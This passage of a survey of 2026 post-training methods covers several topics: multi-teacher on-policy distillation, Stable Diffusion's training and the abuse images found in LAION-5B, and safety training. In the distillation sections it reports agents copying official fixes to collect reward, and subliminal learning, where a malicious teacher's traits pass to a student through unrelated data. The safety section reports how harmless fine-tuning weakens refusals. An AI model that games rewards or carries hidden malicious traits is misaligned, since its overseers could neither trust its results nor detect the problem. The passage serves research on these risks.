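$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_{v} P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the student, $P_T$ is the teacher and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting. The forward version weights by the teacher's.

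Suppose a coding agent has just edited a file and only two tokens can come next, "test" and "submit". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the coding teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04.

A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so many developers look only at the token that the student actually wrote. They score it with

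$$A_t = \log \frac{P_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and use this score where GRPO would use its advantage. In the example, the original student gets +0.59 for writing "test" and −1.61 for writing "submit". It writes each half the time, so its average score is −0.51, exactly the divergence with the sign reversed.

RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Distillation scores each token, and the student no longer has to write a group of answers for comparison. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a group size of 32 for reasoning RL and 1 for distillation. Timbers said on Interconnects that a team with working RL code can add the method with only a few changes, which probably helped it spread.

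The method is also limited because the teacher can only score what the student writes. If the student gives a good first step a probability of 0.001, that step will come up about once in a thousand attempts, so the teacher can rarely reinforce it.

### What was wrong with mixed reinforcement learning

Xiaomi's team describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. AMD's team saw the same effect when RL on instructions lowered Instella-MoE's mathematics score, and repaired it using two teachers, a small version of this method. NVIDIA gives a second reason in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). As the number of task types grows, each batch contains fewer examples of each type, so the training signal for each gets weaker.

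Specialists avoid both problems until the merge, and different teams can build them at the same time. Xiaomi's results suggest that the merge itself costs little:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.9 | the student itself | 84.3 |
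| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | the student itself | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On all six tests in the full results where the best teacher came from RL, the student beat that teacher or scored within a point of it. Some of the see-saw remained, since creative writing fell by almost four points. The other weak result was on BrowseComp, the only test whose best teacher came from SFT, where the student closed less than a third of the gap.

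These figures compare the student with its teachers, so they do not show how well a mixed RL run would have done with the same data and compute. Xiaomi's comparison with ordinary RL covers only AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

Mixing tasks in one RL run does not always cause conflict. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools together, and reports steady gains in all four. In *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that RL on images improved performance on text, raising the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 84.7 to 86.4. Conflict may depend on how different the tasks are. Four kinds of reasoning problem have more in common than a chat and a two-hundred-step software repair. NVIDIA itself still trained its student in a mixed RLVR stage before using the specialists.

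### Who took it from whom

Lambert and Timbers trace the recipe from Xiaomi to DeepSeek and NVIDIA. The link to NVIDIA is fairly clear, since its report uses Xiaomi's name for the method. The link to DeepSeek is less certain. DeepSeek credits earlier research on distilling language models and a 2025 post by Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. Xiaomi cites the same work. DeepSeek already had specialist models in December 2025 and needed only a new way to combine them, so the two companies may have developed the recipe independently from the same public sources.

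Developers still use the older recipes to train the specialists. DeepSeek trains each one with SFT and then GRPO. NVIDIA's chat teacher goes through several rounds of RLHF, using a reward model that reasons before it judges. NVIDIA built that reward model on Ultra because the company had seen strong models exploit smaller reward models. A 2026 model would probably learn to exploit InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model quickly. DeepSeek no longer uses separate reward models. For tasks that a program can't check, the model in training grades answers against written criteria, and RL improves both its grading and its answers.

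### When teachers and student do not match

NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers and merged them in two rounds, with some of the second-round teachers starting from the first merged model. Its report is the most useful of the three because it explains what went wrong. Teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well with the student. NVIDIA's teams had developed the teachers in parallel, many with their own SFT data, so they reasoned in a different style from the student. Each teacher's probabilities became a poor guide when it scored student answers that it would never have produced itself.

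The repair was a short warmup, in which the student trained lightly on examples from the teacher's own SFT data before the merge:

| Test | Student | Merged without warmup | Merged with warmup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional office tasks) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

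The warmup made a large difference on the first two tests. NVIDIA attributes this to the warmup bringing the student's answers into a range that the teacher could judge. This is plausible, but the warmup is itself SFT on good examples, so some of the improvement may have come directly from those examples. The comparison does not include the student's score after the warmup alone, so it doesn't show how much.

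NVIDIA also reports how much of each teacher's advantage the student recovered. If the student starts at 65.8 on SWE-Bench Verified and reaches 71.7 after merging, and its teacher scores 72.5, the student has recovered 5.9 points of the original 6.7-point gap, or 88 percent.

| Test | Student | Final model | Teacher | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
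| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented facts) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The percentages are unreliable where the gap was small. NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point between its reasoning models as noise, and one point is a fifth of the gap on LiveCodeBench. It is still clear that the student picked up habits, such as when to use a tool or decline to answer, but much less of the reasoning teacher's knowledge. That teacher had trained on 40 billion tokens, more than nine-tenths of them science, mathematics and code solutions, largely written by DeepSeek-V4 models. The student had never trained on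 this data and rarely produced such answers, so the teacher had little to reinforce. Xiaomi's poor result on BrowseComp fits the same explanation, although one test is weak evidence.

Timbers mentioned another possible remedy on Interconnects, from a paper he could not name. The student would learn from a specialist's checkpoints in order, perhaps after 250 steps and then after 500, rather than from the finished specialist, so that the teacher was never far ahead. Lambert wanted NVIDIA to release its teachers so that outsiders could test such ideas. With only the final weights and datasets, anyone repeating the merge would first have to rebuild more than ten specialists.

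### Developers that chose another way

Lambert and Timbers list three prominent 2026 models that don't follow this pattern, but GLM-5 is only a partial exception. Z.ai trained it in a sequence of RL stages, for reasoning, for agents and for general conversation. At each stage the model lost some of what it had learned in earlier ones, so the final stage uses on-policy distillation, with the model's own checkpoints from earlier stages as the teachers. Z.ai did not train specialists in parallel, but it used the same loss as the merging recipes to solve much the same problem.

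Lambert and Timbers found no mention of multi-teacher distillation in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot used only text in the SFT data, because adding human-designed examples with images made the model generalize worse. It then ran joint RL on text and images, grouping the tasks by ability instead of by type of input.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June, uses a recipe closer to R1's. Microsoft trained three broad specialists with RL, had them write solutions, fine-tuned a general model on those solutions and then ran more RL. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says human preference data helped the company check whether better benchmark scores made the model better for users, so human judgments still play a part in post-training. Lambert and Timbers praise the recipe as conservative, since a new team that changes too many things at once can easily end up with nothing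 that works.

We don't know how much performance Microsoft gave up, if any. Timbers said he had seen no clear evidence of how much better on-policy distillation is than SFT on the specialists' written solutions. He recalled a DeepSeek report claiming that a general RL stage after such SFT closed the gap to the specialists. NVIDIA considered having its teachers write SFT data before the merge but did not test this systematically. The newer method's popularity is weak evidence that it is better until someone compares the two methods using the same teachers.

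### Adoption since June

Reports from the second half of 2026 show the recipe reaching smaller developers. *Motif 3* (2026), published in August, describes seven specialists merged into one student. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a small model for engineering, uses four specialists. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), also from November, defines its recipe independently of any base model and applies it to one model each from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Testing a recipe on two families is still unusual, and the early work on RLVR lacked this kind of check.

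NVIDIA used the method again for Super, the larger of two new models, but not for the smaller one, Lightning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) says that Super's teachers branched off after 120 steps of RL, from the same checkpoint that became the student. The KMed team also started its specialists and student from the same checkpoint. Starting both from the same checkpoint avoids much of the mismatch that NVIDIA had run into with Ultra. For tasks that belonged to no specialist, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the starting student as the teacher, which discourages the student from drifting on those tasks.

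*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to image generation. It uses LoRA to make four specialist versions of an image generator, including one for rendering text and one for matching human preferences, and merges them into a student that generates an image in four passes through the network. The student beat the original 28-pass model on all six measures, although individual specialists still beat the student on several measures in their own specialties.

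TRL has included a trainer for on-policy distillation from a single teacher since 2024. Someone who wants to merge several teachers has to add the routing. The trainer makes the basic method easy to try, but it predates the merging recipes, so it is little evidence of how many people now use them.

### How deep the agreement goes

Developers who follow the same outline disagree about which loss to use. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because it found that scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. A 1,000-token answer involves more than 100 million teacher probabilities, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's last internal state for each token and recalculates the probabilities when needed. NVIDIA tried matching either the full distribution or the teacher's most likely tokens. It found no improvement overall and consistently worse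 results on some agent tests, including Terminal Bench. It suspects that a teacher's full list of probabilities is unreliable on text the teacher would not have written.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA could each be right about their own models. If DeepSeek's teachers were closer to its student than NVIDIA's were, their full probabilities would have been more trustworthy, but neither report includes a test of this. Among other teams, Motif's had code for the full distribution but used the sampled token, while Micius's uses forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. Xiaomi by default combines the teachers' scores with ordinary rewards for correct answers, while Motif's team turns such rewards off. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists further choices developers must make, such as how much weight to give each teacher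 and what to do when the teachers' habits conflict.

On Interconnects, Timbers gave another example of disagreement, saying that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both change the sampling temperature during RL, but in opposite directions. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. GLM-5's account of its reasoning RL lists many settings but no temperature schedule, and Timbers may have been thinking of the previous generation. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 recommends starting with a high temperature to encourage exploration, then lowering it to make late training less erratic. Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 recommends raising the temperature once rewards level off, because by then the model's answers have become too alike.

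These two pieces of advice address different dangers, and each could suit the model it came from, but a single setting copied from a successful recipe may not work in another. In 2026, developers have adopted a common sequence of stages and family of losses. Their settings still differ, and few developers publish the experiments that would let others choose between them.

### What closed developers disclose

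Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers that release their weights. Cursor, which makes coding software, is a partial exception. Lambert said the company combines on-policy distillation with other RL rewards for its Composer model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may be due to the researchers changing some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release. Even a developer that publishes a technical paper can leave out details. In Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*, the entry for training time reads "The provider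 has not supplied this information."

An apparent consensus among published recipes is therefore a consensus among Chinese developers, NVIDIA and a few others. Their methods may resemble those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but outsiders have no good way to check.

### What else a teacher can pass on

A specialist teacher that has learned to cheat could teach the student to cheat. When NVIDIA trained its software teacher, it deleted later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked attempts to download them, because an agent could otherwise copy the official repair and collect the reward. NVIDIA also trained a safety teacher to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads, such as résumés or support tickets. The published table of recovered gains doesn't include a test of that skill, so it is unclear how much of it survived the merge.

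A less obvious risk is that a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. A model trained on its filtered numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

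The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student had different base models, so the numbers did not contain hidden information that any model could learn. The paper includes a proof for a simple case. In outline, the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Near $\theta_0$, the KL loss for matching the teacher on any text is about $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)^\top H (\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)$, where $H$ is a matrix for which $\delta^\top H \delta$ is never negative. One small training step moves the student by $\eta H \delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with $\delta$ is $\eta\, \delta^\top H \delta$, which is zero or positive. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about, and usually moves toward it in everything that $\delta$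 affects.

Merging recipes come close to these conditions. The teachers and the student share a base model, and NVIDIA's and KMed's recipes address mismatched teachers by starting them all from one checkpoint, which brings their weights even closer. The student also learns more about a teacher by matching its probabilities than by copying its text. In principle, a coding specialist with an unwanted trait could pass it on through unrelated prompts, and reading the training text would not reveal it.

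The effect may well be weaker here, because the proof covers only one small step and a specialist may be thousands of steps away from the student. Other teachers, including one for safety, also pull the student in other directions. Nobody seems to have published a test in a merging recipe, though a basic one would be easy to run. A developer could give one specialist a harmless quirk, such as a fondness for owls, merge it with the others using only coding prompts, and ask the student about its favorite animal.

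## Stable Diffusion and the fine-tuning of image generators

Image generators had a widely shared base model before chat assistants did. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway had designed it, and its training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset from the German nonprofit LAION. Its training followed the usual sequence of broad pretraining, further training on selected data and then fine-tuning, though hobbyists did much of the fine-tuning.

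### Learning to predict noise

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Early versions worked directly on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the strongest of these often took hundreds of GPU-days to train. Their latent diffusion model first uses an encoder network to compress the image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, which a decoder network can turn back into an image. Stable Diffusion reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 color values, to 16,384 numbers. Developers train the encoder and decoder once and can then reuse them for any number of diffusion models.

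In each training step, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a latent $z_0$, and the network tries to predict the noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \big\|^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $c$ is the encoded caption and $t$ is the noise level. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1, where the image is nearly clean, to almost 0, where only noise remains. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The network receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34. If it predicts noise of −0.3, the squared error is 0.04. As in language pretraining, nobody has to write the answers, because the correct answer is the noise the program added.

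To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it predicts, using the caption as a guide. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

### The four checkpoints

*LAION-5B* contains 5.85 billion links to web images, each with the text that accompanied the image. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how its makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text, to discard pairs that did not match. About 2.32 billion of the remaining captions are in English. The model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, lists four checkpoints:

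| Checkpoint | Continued from | Training steps | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | Random weights | 237,000 at low resolution, then 194,000 at full resolution | English LAION images, then 170 million large ones |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 | Images with an aesthetics score above 5 |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 | The same, with 10 percent of captions dropped |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 | A newer aesthetic selection, with 10 percent of captions dropped |

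The aesthetics score came from a small model that predicts how highly people would rate a picture, so human taste influenced Stable Diffusion through the choice of data before any preference tuning. Training on the selected images plays the role of midtraining, but it takes up a far larger share of the run than midtraining did for Olmo 3. Of the 1,171,000 training steps leading to v1-4, 740,000 used images selected for their looks.

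Dropping some captions during training teaches the model to predict noise both with and without a caption. When generating an image, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. If the prediction for one number is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a guidance setting of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1, or 0.9.

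The card has two entries for v1-4, with different step counts and different data. The table uses the second, which matches the checkpoint's own card. A more serious obstacle to repeating the training is that LAION distributed links to images, and about 30 percent of the links that Stanford researchers checked in late 2023 no longer worked. Anyone who downloads the images again gets a different dataset, so an exact repeat requires someone's old copy. It is still possible to train a similar model, and LAION's team reports successful replications of CLIP, Stable Diffusion and another image generator with its data.

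### DreamBooth, LoRA and the derived models

Stable Diffusion could generate pictures of dogs, but not of a particular user's dog. In 2022, Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google addressed this with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on only three to five photographs. It pairs the photographs with a rare word, as in "a photo of sks dog", and trains the model to associate that word with the user's dog. Training also includes ordinary dog pictures generated by the original model, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't make every dog look like the user's.

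DreamBooth originally changed all the diffusion network's weights, but hobbyists soon combined it with LoRA, which produces a small file to add to the base model. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, could run Stable Diffusion's checkpoints and had example scripts for both methods, so a user could fine-tune the model by supplying some photographs and running one command. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a LoRA of a person takes as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes.

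In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 63,288 image LoRAs from one hosting platform, about two-thirds of which were made with two training programs. Among the 13,224 with detailed training records, 12.4 percent used a rare trigger word, but only 1.6 percent used extra pictures or a similar method to preserve the model's existing abilities. DreamBooth had paired the trigger word with such a safeguard, but the trigger word evidently spread much further.

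Nobody has a complete count of derived models, partly because the same file often appears on several sites. Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the most direct descendants. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX.1-dev, so here too people took their know-how with them.

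Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained in use after better models appeared. In *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset from Civitai, 41 percent of LoRAs were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9 percent were for FLUX.1. In the Institute's sample, 4 percent were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 69 percent were for FLUX. The samples come from different dates and perhaps different sites, so comparing them doesn't measure how quickly people switched.

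### Preference tuning reaches images

DPO compares the probabilities of two answers. A diffusion model can't easily give the probability of a finished picture, because many sequences of denoising steps could lead to it. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in November 2023, starts from the whole sequence and replaces the loss with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out the steps. With the constants gathered into $\beta'$, the result is

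$$L = -\log \sigma\Big( -\beta' \big[ (e_\theta^{+} - e_{\text{ref}}^{+}) - (e_\theta^{-} - e_{\text{ref}}^{-}) \big] \Big)$$

where $e$ is the squared error in predicting the noise, + marks the preferred picture, − marks the rejected one, and "ref" is a frozen copy of the starting model. Suppose both errors start at 0.12. Training lowers the error on the preferred picture to 0.10 and raises the other to 0.13. The bracket is −0.03, so with $\beta'$ at 10 the margin is 0.3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall even if the model gets worse at both pictures.

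Wallace's team fine-tuned SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, on about 851,000 comparisons by users of a public image-generation website. On one set of prompts, human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original's about 70 percent of the time. The team took the method from language models, but used human choices rather than GPT-4 ratings like those that trained Zephyr.

GRPO needed a different change. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. The starting noise determines the rest of the path, but GRPO works by making some of a model's random choices more likely, so it needs random choices along the way. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the direction to compensate, which in theory leaves the overall range of pictures unchanged. Each step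 then has a probability that training can raise or lower. The model makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards as it does for answers to a mathematics problem.

This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a test in which a program checks the number, color and position of objects. The training reward used the same kind of check, so the gain is mainly evidence that the model learned to satisfy such prompts.

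Work in 2026 has concentrated on efficiency and on identifying which generation steps make a picture good. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses pictures from earlier versions of the model and corrects for the difference between versions. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if the model makes new pictures for every update, the old and new probabilities are equal and GRPO's clipping has no effect. Tuning a clipping limit carried over from a text recipe may therefore make no difference.

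### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B spared many developers from collecting their own images, but it exposed them all to the same filtering failure. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset linked to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images and said outside organizations had validated 1,008 of them.

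David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology. His team could not lawfully collect the images to look for abuse. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the researchers instead submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They began with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is permitted to view such material, checked the matches. The team then used the confirmed cases to find more candidates, and used a separate classifier to look for images not yet on any list. Finally, it compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

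The confirmed cases are strong evidence that the material was there, but they do not give a total. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what his team had found. LAION had filtered the data using keywords and its own classifier. Thiel said checking with a child safety organization during collection would have removed every known image. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew abuse images might be in their data.

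LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone who held a copy to delete or clean it. Publishing a corrected version was difficult because, if LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links.

*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes the solution. In early 2023, LAION had calculated fingerprints of its images to guard against people swapping the pictures behind its links. It compared these fingerprints with about 16 million entries on lists from child protection organizations in Britain and Canada, and with Thiel's list. This identified 2,236 links for removal without anyone opening them. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which ones led to abuse. People with old copies can delete every link that is missing from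 the new version.

The cleaned dataset, released on August 30, 2024, has about 5.5 billion pairs. A stricter version also leaves out most explicit images of adults.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes much larger estimates. But it is an upper bound only for links that match these lists. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone has resized the picture, and the lists cannot include images that no organization has found. LAION also argues that many of the links were probably dead by 2023, but they may have worked when developers trained their models in 2022.

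### Models already trained

Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it, and nobody can find the effect of one image in the weights and delete it. Retraining on the cleaned data would remove the influence of the identified images, but the new model might still be able to produce abuse images. Thiel noted that the early models had trained on both explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, and that these models are good at combining concepts. How much the abuse images added to this ability is unknown.

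He therefore wanted developers and hosting sites to withdraw the models too. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked the company why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. A community account soon posted a copy, and Hugging Face later listed 2.36 million downloads for it. The removal also didn't affect models already derived from the original, of which Thiel had estimated there were probably thousands.

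Other evidence suggests that such recalls rarely work. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sites with descriptions advertising uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 41 percent had copies on other sites, and 12 percent remained accessible after the original site banned them. The total counts versions and copies separately, so there were fewer distinct models. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. People who have downloaded a model's weights do not receive fixes through updates, as users of a software library do, and those who want the harmful ability have no reason to look for a fix.

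### What later developers filtered

Stability AI had started to filter more strictly before Thiel's report. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, it dropped images that LAION's classifier rated more than 10 percent likely to be explicit. A few weeks later, for the last part of version 2.1's training, it loosened the filter by raising that threshold to 98 percent. Many users stayed with 1.5 anyway. Black Forest Labs says in its 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext that it filtered explicit material from pretraining data and worked with Britain's Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images from post-training data. LAION now recommends such partnerships, having found that classifiers and keywords are not enough.

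Developers of closed models took other approaches. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI said it did not use LAION data and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors. Google trained its Imagen model partly on a LAION dataset, but decided in 2022 not to release the model publicly after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Thiel suspected that other companies' training data had similar problems. He could examine LAION-5B because it was public, and he regretted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their data. Better filtering may have made these versions safer, but outsiders can no longer check the data as he did.

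Even with openness, filtering is limited because a user can fine-tune an open-weight model on whatever the developer left out. Africa and colleagues therefore looked for a way to screen LoRA files without generating any pictures. They trained a simple classifier on the main direction in which each file changes the model's layers. On harmless face LoRAs, it distinguished adult, youth and child subjects with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This could help a hosting site decide which files to investigate. However, a LoRA of a child's face may be entirely innocent, and the team did not test the method on abusive files.

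## Safety training: refusals, flattery and later fine-tuning

Filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, but developers of chat assistants rely more on teaching the model to decline harmful requests. This safety training uses the same losses, libraries and kinds of data as training for any other skill, so it can spread between developers as easily as a mathematics dataset can. Further training can weaken its effect, even when the new examples are harmless.

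### Teaching a model to refuse

In SFT, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals. A request for help breaking into a house might be paired with "I can't help with that," and training makes this answer more probable. A model trained only on such pairs may start refusing anything that sounds suspicious, so developers add harmless prompts that sound similar and pair them with useful answers, such as career advice for someone who asks how to break into publishing. Developers can then use preference tuning on comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt, as Meta did for Llama 2 with a separate reward model for safety.

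Tülu 3's safety data is public. Of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT set, 110,983 (about 12 percent) come from three safety datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each, a mixture of direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless ones. The other 10,983 come from CoCoNot, which also covers requests a model should decline or question for other reasons, such as missing information or treating the model as a person. Where the original answers came from a weaker model, Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones. Lambert and colleagues report that CoCoNot's acceptable prompts that resemble ones a model should decline helped prevent unnecessary refusals.

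Without the three datasets, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The score is an average over six tests, in which a classifier called WildGuard decides whether the model refused. Two of the tests also give credit for answering harmless requests, which is one reason a model without safety data can still score fairly well. These are the averages after each stage, with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct for comparison:

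| Tülu 3 size | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

Safety was highest after SFT at every model size. In the smallest model, most of the later drop came from disguised requests. Its score on Do-Anything-Now, which consists of such requests, fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 in the final model, while its score on WildGuardTest, which has more plain requests than disguised ones, fell only from 99.2 to 98.5. On XSTest, where more than half of the prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, its score rose from 90.4 to 93.3. These changes are consistent with the model becoming more compliant in general.

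The preference data may explain part of the shift. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and none of these directly rewards a refusal. The largest model's recovery from 85.5 to 86.7 is harder to explain, because its RLVR stage used only mathematics problems, but a change this small may be noise.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

People who download a finished assistant often fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects refusals. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

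GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 31.8 percent after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, Stanford's set of ordinary instructions. Before fine-tuning, its rate was 1.8 percent in another test by the same researchers. The two tests used different system prompts, which affect the rate, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much fine-tuning weakened the model's safety. Fine-tuning on other harmless datasets also made GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model less safe.

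Qi's team suggested two reasons for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training on the new data may favor helpfulness over caution. The Alpaca dataset, for example, trains a model to carry out almost any instruction it receives. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, so fine-tuning the same assistant on the same data with different settings can produce models that differ in safety.

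After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models were consistently less safe in some categories than in others. The weaker categories included malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. This happened with both companies' models and every harmless dataset in the study. The two companies may have collected too little safety data in the same areas, or the pattern may come from pretraining. Qi's team could not tell which because the training data is private.

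These results are from 2023, and the rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer kind of model, language models that take speech and other sounds as input. The fine-tuned models refused less often but still detected harmful content internally, which suggests that fine-tuning had not simply erased their ability to recognize it.

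### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

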